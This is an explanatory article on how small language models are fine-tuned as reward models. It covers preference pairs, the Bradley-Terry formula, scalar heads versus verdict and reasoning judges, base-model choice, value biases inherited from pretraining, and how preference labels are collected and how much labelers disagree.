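# Small language models fine-tuned as reward models: how they are trained and used to score responses

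## What a small reward model is and where it fits in alignment training

A reward model, also called a scorer, is a language model that developers have retrained to judge text instead of writing it. Given a prompt and a response, it rates how good the response is. The rating stands in for the opinion of the people whose choices supplied the training data. "Small" means roughly 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Modern language models have from billions to trillions of parameters, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on this kind of training.

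Reward models exist because pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, teaches the model only to predict the next piece of text written by people. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of a 2020 project, notes that a model that predicts what a person would write might make up facts when it is unsure. Nobody has a formula for a good summary that a training program could maximise, but people can usually say which of two summaries they prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that such comparisons are often easier and more reliable than numerical grades. A reward model is trained on many of these comparisons so that a computer can score text on demand.

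### One prompt through the pipeline

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. Because the draw is random, the model can answer the same prompt in many different ways. Researchers use the term "policy" for the model they are trying to align. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

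Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg to keep the yolk soft?" and the policy samples two responses. Response A is to boil the egg for six minutes and then put it in cold water. Response B is to boil it for twelve minutes, with the claim that the yolk will be runny. A person or a stronger language model marks A as better. The prompt and its two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, are a preference pair.

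Real projects collect many comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

A separate language model then learns from the pairs to give the chosen response the higher score. The base model is the model a developer starts from, which may be freshly pretrained or already tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is the extra training that turns it into a reward model. In the last stage, the policy answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers, with no further human labeling. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 unlabeled prompts.

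Developers use the scores in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline, lowers it for those that score below, and limits the size of each update. A second network, the value function, estimates the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it needs no value function.

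Both methods usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. The training program subtracts from the score a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. The reward model was trained only on responses like those the original policy wrote, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's responses grow less like them. In the summarization project, OpenAI found that optimizing the policy hard enough against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

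### From two scores to a probability

People disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a reward model that treated every label as certain would learn a lot of noise. Reward models therefore usually predict the probability that one response is preferred to another.

The standard rule for doing so is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the scorer gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, and strength is the exponential of the score, then

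P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say the scorer gives the six-minute egg 1.9 and the twelve-minute egg −0.4. The difference is 2.3, and the sigmoid of 2.3 is about 0.91: the model predicts that 91 people in 100 would choose the first answer. Equal scores give 50%.

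The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 91%. The training data only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't set a common zero point, and zero can mean something different for each prompt. A score of 1.9 for the egg answer and 0.6 for a poem written for another prompt therefore doesn't mean the egg answer is better than the poem. Scoring higher than the other answer to the same prompt means the egg answer is probably better than that one, but not necessarily good.

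This is harmless for most uses. Best-of-n compares candidates for one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes any shared offset. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such functions also lead to the same best policy when training maximises the score with a KL penalty. Developers can still fix a zero point where it is convenient, as Ouyang and colleagues did by shifting their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

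The formula assumes that people's preferences form a consistent ranking, because it gives each response a single score. But a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *From Approximation to Emergence* justifies Bradley-Terry by its simple training loss and acknowledges that it leaves out some of the ways in which preferences vary.

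### Turning a text generator into a judge

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that reward models are built from language models because judging a response requires understanding both the prompt and what would be an appropriate answer to it, and a language model has already acquired much of that understanding from pretraining. A few tens of thousands of preference pairs would be far too few to teach an untrained network English or a subject such as cooking, but they can be enough to teach a model that already handles both which answers people like.

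Turning a language model into a reward model takes only a small change to its architecture. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which successive layers revise using the tokens before it. A final linear layer, the language-modelling head, converts the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are turned into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this head with a linear layer that has a single output, the score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which the new layer takes the hidden state at the last token as its input. In a model that processes text from left to right, that is the position where information from the whole prompt and response is available. Fine-tuning on preference pairs then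 adjusts the new layer, and usually the rest of the network, so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones.

The result is a scalar reward model. It reads one response at a time and outputs only a number, such as 1.9 for the six-minute egg.

A verdict model keeps the language-modelling head. It reads the prompt and both responses together, with an instruction to name the better one, and outputs a single token, such as "A". The gap between the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" still provides a numerical signal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for a 14-billion-parameter model in *CAMEL* and found that verdicts with a wide gap were much more likely to be correct.

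A reasoning judge writes an explanation before giving its verdict. In the egg example, it might write, "Twelve minutes sets the yolk hard, so Response B gives the wrong time and a false promise. Better response: A." A reader can check that explanation, unlike a bare score of 1.9, but it makes the output much longer. One 32-billion-parameter judge in Zhu and colleagues' comparison generated about 900 tokens per decision on one benchmark and 1,100 on another, compared with one token for a bare verdict. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), written rationales also make the output more variable.

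Whether writing before judging improves accuracy depends on the comparison. Lambert's textbook says judges that write first tend to trail ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report more favourable results. Their model averaged 76.8% across three benchmarks when it gave only a verdict and 82.9% when it always wrote a reflection first. The higher score beat every scalar model in the comparison, including ones with 70 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from the harder tests. On RewardBench, the oldest of the three, reflection added 2.3 points, and the best scalar model still scored higher.

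### Why the scorer is often smaller than the policy

A scorer has to run on every candidate, so any saving on a single rating is multiplied by the number of candidates. Best-of-16 sampling requires sixteen ratings for each response the user sees. Reinforcement learning requires even more ratings. Each of Ouyang and colleagues' training runs used 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt, one response and one score, and OpenAI's summarization project used a million.

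Memory is the tighter constraint. A PPO run needs the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy for measuring KL divergence, the scorer and the value function. In InstructGPT, the value function began as a copy of the scorer, so the scorer's size counted twice. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 6-billion-parameter (6B) model take up 12 gigabytes and those of a 175B model take up 350, before the training program stores anything else. GRPO reduces memory use by dropping the value function, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but the scorer still takes up memory.

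Scoring a response is also faster than generating one. A policy must run 300 times in sequence to generate 300 tokens, because each token depends on those before it, while a scalar reward model processes all the tokens of the finished text in one parallel pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, puts specialised single-pass models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and text-generating models at half a second to five seconds, though the gap varies with hardware, model size and input length. A reasoning judge loses most of this speed advantage because it generates text before giving its score.

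A small scorer may not be good enough. The intuition in its favour is that recognising a good answer takes less skill than composing one. This is plausible for tone or for following instructions, but less so for a long mathematical argument, where spotting the false step may take about as much skill as avoiding it.

InstructGPT is the best-known early case of a reward model that differs in size from the policy it trains, and the reasons were mostly practical. Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used a single 6B reward model for all of them, so the reward model was about 29 times smaller than the largest policy and more than four times larger than the smallest. They also tried 175B reward models, which could potentially predict the labelers' choices better. But training at that size was less stable, which made those models a poor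 starting point for the value function, and running a 175B reward model alongside a 175B value function would have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of settings and produced equally strong policies. Using one reward model also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

So the choice of a smaller scorer was not evidence that smaller scorers judge better. One of the two reasons for it has since weakened, because a GRPO run has no value function to initialise, and instability in the scorer's training matters there only if it harms the scorer itself. The other reason still holds, since a smaller scorer needs less compute.

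### When no learned scorer is needed

Some answers can be checked by a rule instead of a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, where the reward is 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses these rewards in the same way it would use a reward model's scores. For code, software tests can provide the reward. Such rules take very little compute and have no learned preferences for the policy to exploit, but they need a reference answer or a test, which tasks like writing a tactful letter of condolence don't have.

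Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate scorer even where the only evidence is human preference. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual goal, a high score minus a KL penalty of strength β, and worked out what the best possible policy π would look like. Rearranged, their solution expresses the score of a response y to a prompt x through the policy's own probabilities:

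r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to add up. But Z depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. The resulting loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting policy. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

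The original, offline form of DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs collected before training. As the policy changes, those pairs resemble its current responses less and less. Online DPO instead samples new pairs from the policy during training. There are so many of these pairs that online DPO usually goes back to using a reward model to label them.

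## Choosing the base model and the form of the score

Anyone building a scorer must decide what it will output, how much of the network to train and which language model to start from. The form of the output largely determines how long scoring takes, since producing a single number takes milliseconds while writing a judgment can take half a minute. The base model affects both the scorer's accuracy and the values it rewards.

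### Turning a hidden state into a score

In a scalar reward model, a tiny linear layer replaces the language-modelling head. In Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers, the layer has 2,048 weights, w, and one constant, b.

To score a response, a program joins it to the prompt, adds the markers that the base model uses to separate the turns of a chat, and runs the whole sequence through the network once. It takes the hidden state h at the last token that isn't padding and computes

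r = w·h + b.

The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight in w and adding the results. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with w = (1.0, −0.6, 0.5) and b = 0.2. If the six-minute egg answer ends in the hidden state (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), its score is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.9. If the twelve-minute answer ends in (−0.4, 0.5, 0.2), its score is −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.4.

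The weights usually start at random values, so the first scores are noise. Training then adjusts w but not b, because b cancels out of the difference between two scores. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of what scorers' hidden states contain, leaves b out of the formula.

The new layer can also have several outputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained some scorers to rate attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity separately. They then searched for the weighted sum of these ratings that best predicted which response people preferred.

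### Why the last token matters

A score computed from an earlier token's hidden state would miss everything after that token. For example, the twelve-minute answer goes wrong when it says the yolk will be runny, which comes too late to affect the hidden state at "twelve". Ideally the last token is the end token, a special symbol that a model outputs when it has finished, because its hidden state also reflects that the response is complete.

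Finding that position is a common source of bugs. Programs process responses in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that every row has the same length. If the padding is on the right, code that always uses the last column will read the score from a padding token for every response except the longest.

A less obvious bug arises when a model has no padding token of its own. The trainer described in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, then uses the end token as padding. Code that finds the last real token by skipping padding will also skip the genuine end token and read the token before it. This does little harm if it happens in both training and use, but if the padding settings change in between, the scorer reads a position it wasn't trained on.

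Truncation can also make training pairs misleading or useless. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) cut prompt and response to 512 tokens to train the scorer in *Or Else*, their comparison of reinforcement learning methods. The label no longer matches the text if the decisive mistake comes after the cut, and the scorer learns nothing from the pair if the two responses differ only after it. Hugging Face's trainer instead discards any pair in which either sequence exceeds a limit, 1,024 tokens by default. That avoids misleading examples, but the scorer is not trained on long responses, which a policy may well write later.

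Responses can also lack an end token because the policy hit its length limit. The reward model then computes the score at an ordinary word in mid-sentence, a position it rarely or never scored in training, so the score is unreliable. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any such response, which also encourages the policy to finish its answers.

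### Reading a score from "A" and "B"

A verdict model needs no new layer, because the program can look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" in the output of the language-modelling head.

This is closer to the scalar head than it looks. The language-modelling head has its own weight vector for each token, say u_A for "A" and u_B for "B". The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is

log [p(A) / p(B)] = (u_A − u_B)·h,

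which is again a weighted sum of the last hidden state. But these weights come from pretraining instead of a random start, and h now reflects both responses, so the network can compare them point by point.

Reading both responses at once introduces position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second) regardless of content. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. For example, if a model's preference for the six-minute egg answer contributes 1.2 to the log-ratio and coming first adds 0.5, that answer scores 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 when it comes first, a probability of 85%. When it comes second, it scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, or 67%. Averaging the two scores gives 1.2, or 77%, which removes the bias. The cancellation is exact only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Some developers look only at the verdicts and treat a pair as a tie if the winner changes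 with the order.

A verdict identifies the better of two responses, but both may be bad. To score a single response, a developer can ask the model a yes-or-no question about it and use the probability of "yes". *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly used an 8-billion-parameter model to classify whether an answer drew on the relevant cultural norm, and made the probability of the "grounded" class part of the reward. Asking a judge for a mark from 1 to 10 works less well for ranking. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, language models often gave the same mark to several of the four candidates (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

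### Reasoning only about hard cases

Zhu and colleagues found that writing a reflection before the verdict helped most on difficult comparisons. Reasoning only about those would save computation. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hybrid that does this with a single network, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The model was trained in two stages on about 20,000 preference pairs. The first stage taught it to put nearly all its probability on "A" or "B" as its first token. The second used GRPO to teach it to reason before answering whenever the word "tie" came after the instructions. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format.

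In use, the model always gives a quick verdict first. The program then measures confidence in two ways, by the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B" and by how much probability went to the twenty most likely other tokens. If both measures indicate less confidence than the average for correct verdicts in the training data, the program appends "tie" and the model reasons. The text up to that point is unchanged, so the program can reuse its earlier computation.

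Wu and colleagues tested the models on three sets of preference pairs: RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning; RM-Bench, where the responses differ more subtly; and JudgeBench, where the task is to identify objectively correct answers to hard problems. The 8B model averaged 77.6% when it gave only quick verdicts, 84.2% when it always reasoned and 84.3% as a hybrid. The hybrid used 22.5% fewer tokens than the model that always reasoned, but the reduction varied from 39% on RewardBench to only 6% on JudgeBench.

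The hybrid matched constant reasoning but was still slow. It sent about 61% of pairs to the reasoning stage, so the average decision took 19 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 26 seconds for constant reasoning and 0.12 seconds for a quick verdict. The program caught 1,459 of the 1,523 quick mistakes that reasoning would have corrected, but this is less impressive given how many pairs it sent to reasoning.

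On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the quick verdict in 25.7% of pairs, but it gave the wrong verdict in another 18.1% where the quick one was right. Always picking the better mode for each pair would have given 90.3% accuracy, compared with the hybrid's 73.0%, so better routing could raise accuracy by far more than it has so far.

A scalar reward model came close to these results with a fraction of the compute at inference. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same 8B base model, averaged 83.2% in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and its 4B version tied with the 4B hybrid at 81.4%. But Skywork's developers used about 20 million annotated examples, a thousand times as many as the hybrid's. Reasoning may therefore be most attractive to a developer who has few labels and can accept slow judgments.

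### The cost of ranking many responses

The forms differ most when there are many candidates. With a 100-token prompt and sixteen responses of 300 tokens each, a scalar reward model reads each response once. A verdict model can find a winner by knockout, which takes fifteen comparisons (n − 1 for n responses), or thirty passes if it judges each pair in both orders. The table excludes the tokens in the judging instructions and assumes that a reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens per judgment, close to what Zhu and colleagues measured.

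| Form | Passes to find the best of 16 | Tokens read | Tokens written | Score for a single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | 6,400 | 0 | Yes, comparable within one prompt |
| Verdict model, both orders | 30 | 21,000 | 30 | No |
| Reasoning judge comparing pairs, both orders | 30 | 21,000 | 30,000 | No |

The written tokens account for most of the time a reasoning judge takes.

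Ranking all sixteen responses widens the gap between the two kinds of model. The scalar model needs no more than its sixteen passes, since sorting the scores takes almost no compute. Sorting with a verdict model takes up to 49 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or 120. Comparing every pair in both orders means processing 168,000 tokens. Methods that use fewer comparisons also depend on consistent verdicts. If a model's verdicts form a cycle, which a scalar model's scores can't do, the winner of a knockout depends on which responses are paired.

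### How much of the network to train

Training every weight lets the model change the most, but it also takes the most memory, because the program stores a gradient and several running statistics for each parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 10 gigabytes for a 0.6B model and 128 for an 8B one, not counting memory for the text being processed. This is manageable for the smallest scorers, and Yuan and colleagues trained all the weights of their 0.6B and 4B scalar models.

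Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources than training all the weights. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 32, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 3% of the original 4.2 million. A variant called DoRA splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies the low-rank correction to the direction.

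LoRA adapters don't cover the new head of a scalar reward model, so Hugging Face tells users to list the head explicitly as a part to train and save. Otherwise, the head may keep its random initial weights, so training can only adjust the adapters to compensate. If the head isn't saved with the adapters, reloading the model can create a different random head and make the scores meaningless.

Freezing the whole language model and training only a head takes the least compute. Rane and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a consumer graphics card. Their head was a network of about a million parameters that took the last hidden state as input. After three passes through 8,000 preference pairs, the model ranked 60–61% of its training pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

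The frozen 1B model's poor result doesn't necessarily mean that frozen models contain too little information. Huo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover qualities such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity from the frozen hidden states of various models. With two possible labels for each quality, the classifiers averaged 75.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no reward training. They averaged 77.9% and 79.6% on two reward models built from it, so preference training seems to add a few points to what classifiers can already recover from the base model. The 1B model's result could come from its size, the compression, noisy labels or the small dataset. Rane and colleagues didn't train an unfrozen version for comparison.

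### TinyRM: scorers with 150 and 400 million parameters

A scorer can start from an encoder instead of a model that writes from left to right. An encoder learns by filling in masked words, and its hidden state at every position draws on the text both before and after it. It can't easily write a long answer, but a scorer doesn't need to. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) used the ModernBERT family of encoders to build scorers called TinyRM in two sizes, with 150 million and 400 million parameters.

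Pan tried three ways of getting a judgment out of the encoder. The first attached a classification head to a summary of the hidden states, the standard approach for this kind of model. The second labelled individual tokens as belonging to a good or bad response. Neither worked well. The third, which makes TinyRM a verdict model, gave the encoder an instruction and both responses, numbered 0 and 1, followed by the sentence "The better option is choice" and a blank. The encoder learned to fill the blank with the number of the better response. This worked much better, perhaps because the task resembles the encoder's original training.

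Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety. Some runs froze the encoder's lower layers, which hold general knowledge of language, and some used DoRA, which gave the best reasoning specialists. The results on RewardBench, as percentages of pairs judged correctly, were:

| Scorer | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
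| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One 400M model for all three domains | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

In reasoning, a 400M-parameter specialist model slightly outscored a model 175 times its size. Chat was the smaller model's weakest area. Pan suspected that larger models benefit from their earlier training on conversations, and an extra round of such training did raise the smaller model's chat score to 83.9.

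The comparison favours TinyRM in two ways. RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response separately, whereas TinyRM takes both responses as input and can compare them. Pan acknowledges that the two set-ups aren't equivalent. The 86.4 also comes from three specialist models, each tested only on its own subject, so a real system would need a way to choose the specialist for each prompt. A single model covering all the subjects scored almost eleven points lower, worse even than the 150M specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general scorer either.

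TinyRM is good evidence that a very small model can judge pairs in a narrow domain, but weaker evidence that such a model could replace a general-purpose scorer. Pan left testing each technique separately to later work, so it isn't clear how much freezing or DoRA contributed.

### Which base model to start from

In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether this was a good default by training scorers from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the same preference data for every model and chose a suitable learning rate for each. Replacing the Llama model with the best one of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Google's Gemma 2 family were consistently better.

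Few developers can try 40 models, so Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for published test results that predict which models will make good scorers. Results on several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with scorer quality, but the models that led a given benchmark often did not make the best scorers. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters picked out the best candidates more reliably than any single benchmark. Developers can reasonably use it to draw up a shortlist, but they still have to train a scorer from each model on the list.

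A developer also has to choose between versions of the same model. After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and most developers go on to DPO or reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models to compare these stages, among other things. They used several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including three from Tulu 3, an open project that released its model after each stage. Their benchmark asks a scorer to find the one correct response among four, so guessing gives 25% on most of it. The best scorer from each starting point, trained on the same combined preference data, achieved:

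| Base model | Average | Math | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Tulu 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
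| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The average covers six domains, and the table shows three of them. The instruction-tuned versions beat the pretrained ones by 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. About half of each gain comes from the Ties domain, which uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good scorer should rate every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any particular correct answer. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics would gain much less from switching to Llama Instruct.

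The scorers built from Qwen and Llama Instruct have almost the same average, but the Qwen scorer is ten points better at math and ten points worse at safety. Its math score also beats the 69.9 of the scorer that Malik and colleagues built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen models are themselves strong at math, and such abilities seem to carry over to the scorer. For a scorer with a narrow purpose, the base model's skill in that area is probably a better guide than its overall ranking.

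The studies disagree somewhat about the effects of supervised fine-tuning and the stages after it. Ahrabian and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised the reward model's RewardBench score by 15.5%, from 72.9 to 84.2, and that the later alignment steps lowered it by 3% to 5%. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning added only 3.3 points, and the later stages made almost no difference. The two studies used different benchmarks, and Malik and colleagues trained on far more data, about 350,000 preference pairs, which may have made up for some of the missing instruction tuning. Both results support starting from a model that has had at least supervised fine-tuning.

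Scorers also give somewhat higher ratings to text from their base model's family. Malik and colleagues had scorers built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group of scorers ranked its own family's responses higher than the other groups did, regardless of the preference data used to train it. The effect was small, but it could distort comparisons between responses from different models. When a scorer is used to train a policy, however, it can help if the two share a lineage.

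### Values inherited from pretraining

Two reward models can do equally well on a benchmark and still favor different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens among all possible one-token answers, not just a sample. They repeated the test with 54 prompts, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best.

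The study turned the ratings into a measure of values using lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two broad themes. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". For positive prompts, Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based scorers ranked communion words higher. For negative prompts the pattern reversed, as it should if the scorers really differ in what they reward. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, five of the ten highest-rated tokens for Gemma-based scorers were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based scorers, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

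Different developers had trained these scorers on different data, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the base model causes the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assign to these words, and found the same pattern both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. They also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, using the idea behind DPO that the ratio between two models' probabilities defines a reward. The calculation gave more weight to tokens that either model was likely to output. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, that reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

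Finally, they trained their own scorers from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They also trained on another dataset in four sizes, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data shrank the gap, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. However, scorers built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, still differed from the Llama and Gemma scorers after 100,000 pairs.

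Two scorers from other developers showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too. The controlled experiments also trained only LoRA adapters, at a hundredth of the learning rate Hugging Face suggests for them. Training all the weights or using a higher learning rate might remove the bias with less data, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

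One-word answers are an unusual test, and the study did not use the scores to train policies. A preference for "freedom" over "love" may matter little in scoring a recipe. It could matter more in scoring advice about a career or a family conflict, where several answers are defensible and the preference data gives little guidance. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure such preferences, so a developer choosing between two base models of similar accuracy would have to compare their scores on prompts that ask for this kind of advice.

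## Collecting and cleaning the preference data

To build a preference dataset, a developer needs prompts, at least two responses to each, a label for which response is better, and a rule for handling pairs that labelers disagree on. Public datasets contain tens of millions of pairs, but adding them in bulk does little to improve a reward model until someone checks the labels.

### Prompts and responses

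The prompts should resemble what users will ask the policy. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA, from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled by topic and complexity, or by language, which keeps less common kinds of request in the dataset.

Real conversations may contain few examples of a specialised subject, so some developers use language models to write prompts. Yuan and colleagues built the prompts for their cultural scorers from 1,636 social norms. Language models wrote questions based on up to three situations per norm, each hinting at the norm without stating it. Other models then tried to answer the questions and checked whether the norm could be worked out from the situation. They revised or discarded the questions that failed, leaving 4,192.

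Wang and colleagues used 17 models to generate responses and took the two answers to each prompt from different models. The scorer can learn from the differences between models, but it learns little about judging responses of similar quality from a pair with an obvious winner. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between long research reports by asking people to compare only the two best candidates for each question.

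### Labels from people

Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of responses independently. Each annotator picked the better response, rated it "slightly better" (1 point), "better" (2) or "much better" (3), and explained the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed work experience as software engineers.

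Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result to get each pair's final label. If five people score the egg pair 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the six-minute answer, the three closest scores are 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the six-minute answer is labelled "better". Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie. The team dropped a pair if even its three closest scores differed by more than 2 points. They published the ties but didn't train on them.

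The finished dataset has about 40,000 samples. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, is 0.89. But this was calculated after outlying scores and disputed pairs were removed, so it is a poor measure of how often people initially disagree.

### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

Without such filtering, agreement is much lower, as with the 72.6% among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, cite 63% for an early helpfulness dataset from Anthropic. People are also inconsistent in their own choices. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the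 pattern is consistent with many labels recording a near-tie.

A scorer tested against individual human labels therefore can't reach 100%, however good it is. The agreement rate gives a rough idea of the ceiling. Suppose that on every pair each annotator sides with the majority opinion with probability q. Two annotators agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

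For an agreement rate of 72.6%, q is about 0.84, so a perfect scorer, one that always picks the majority's favourite, would match about 84% of the labels.

Real disagreements are less evenly spread. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and the rest are coin flips. Agreement is again about 72.6%, but now a perfect scorer matches the clear 45% of the labels and half of the others, for a total of only 73%. So the ceiling on accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreements are spread. For the Anthropic dataset's 63% agreement, the same calculation gives 63% to 75%. Judging by accuracy alone, a scorer that matches 70% of such labels may be mediocre or nearly perfect.

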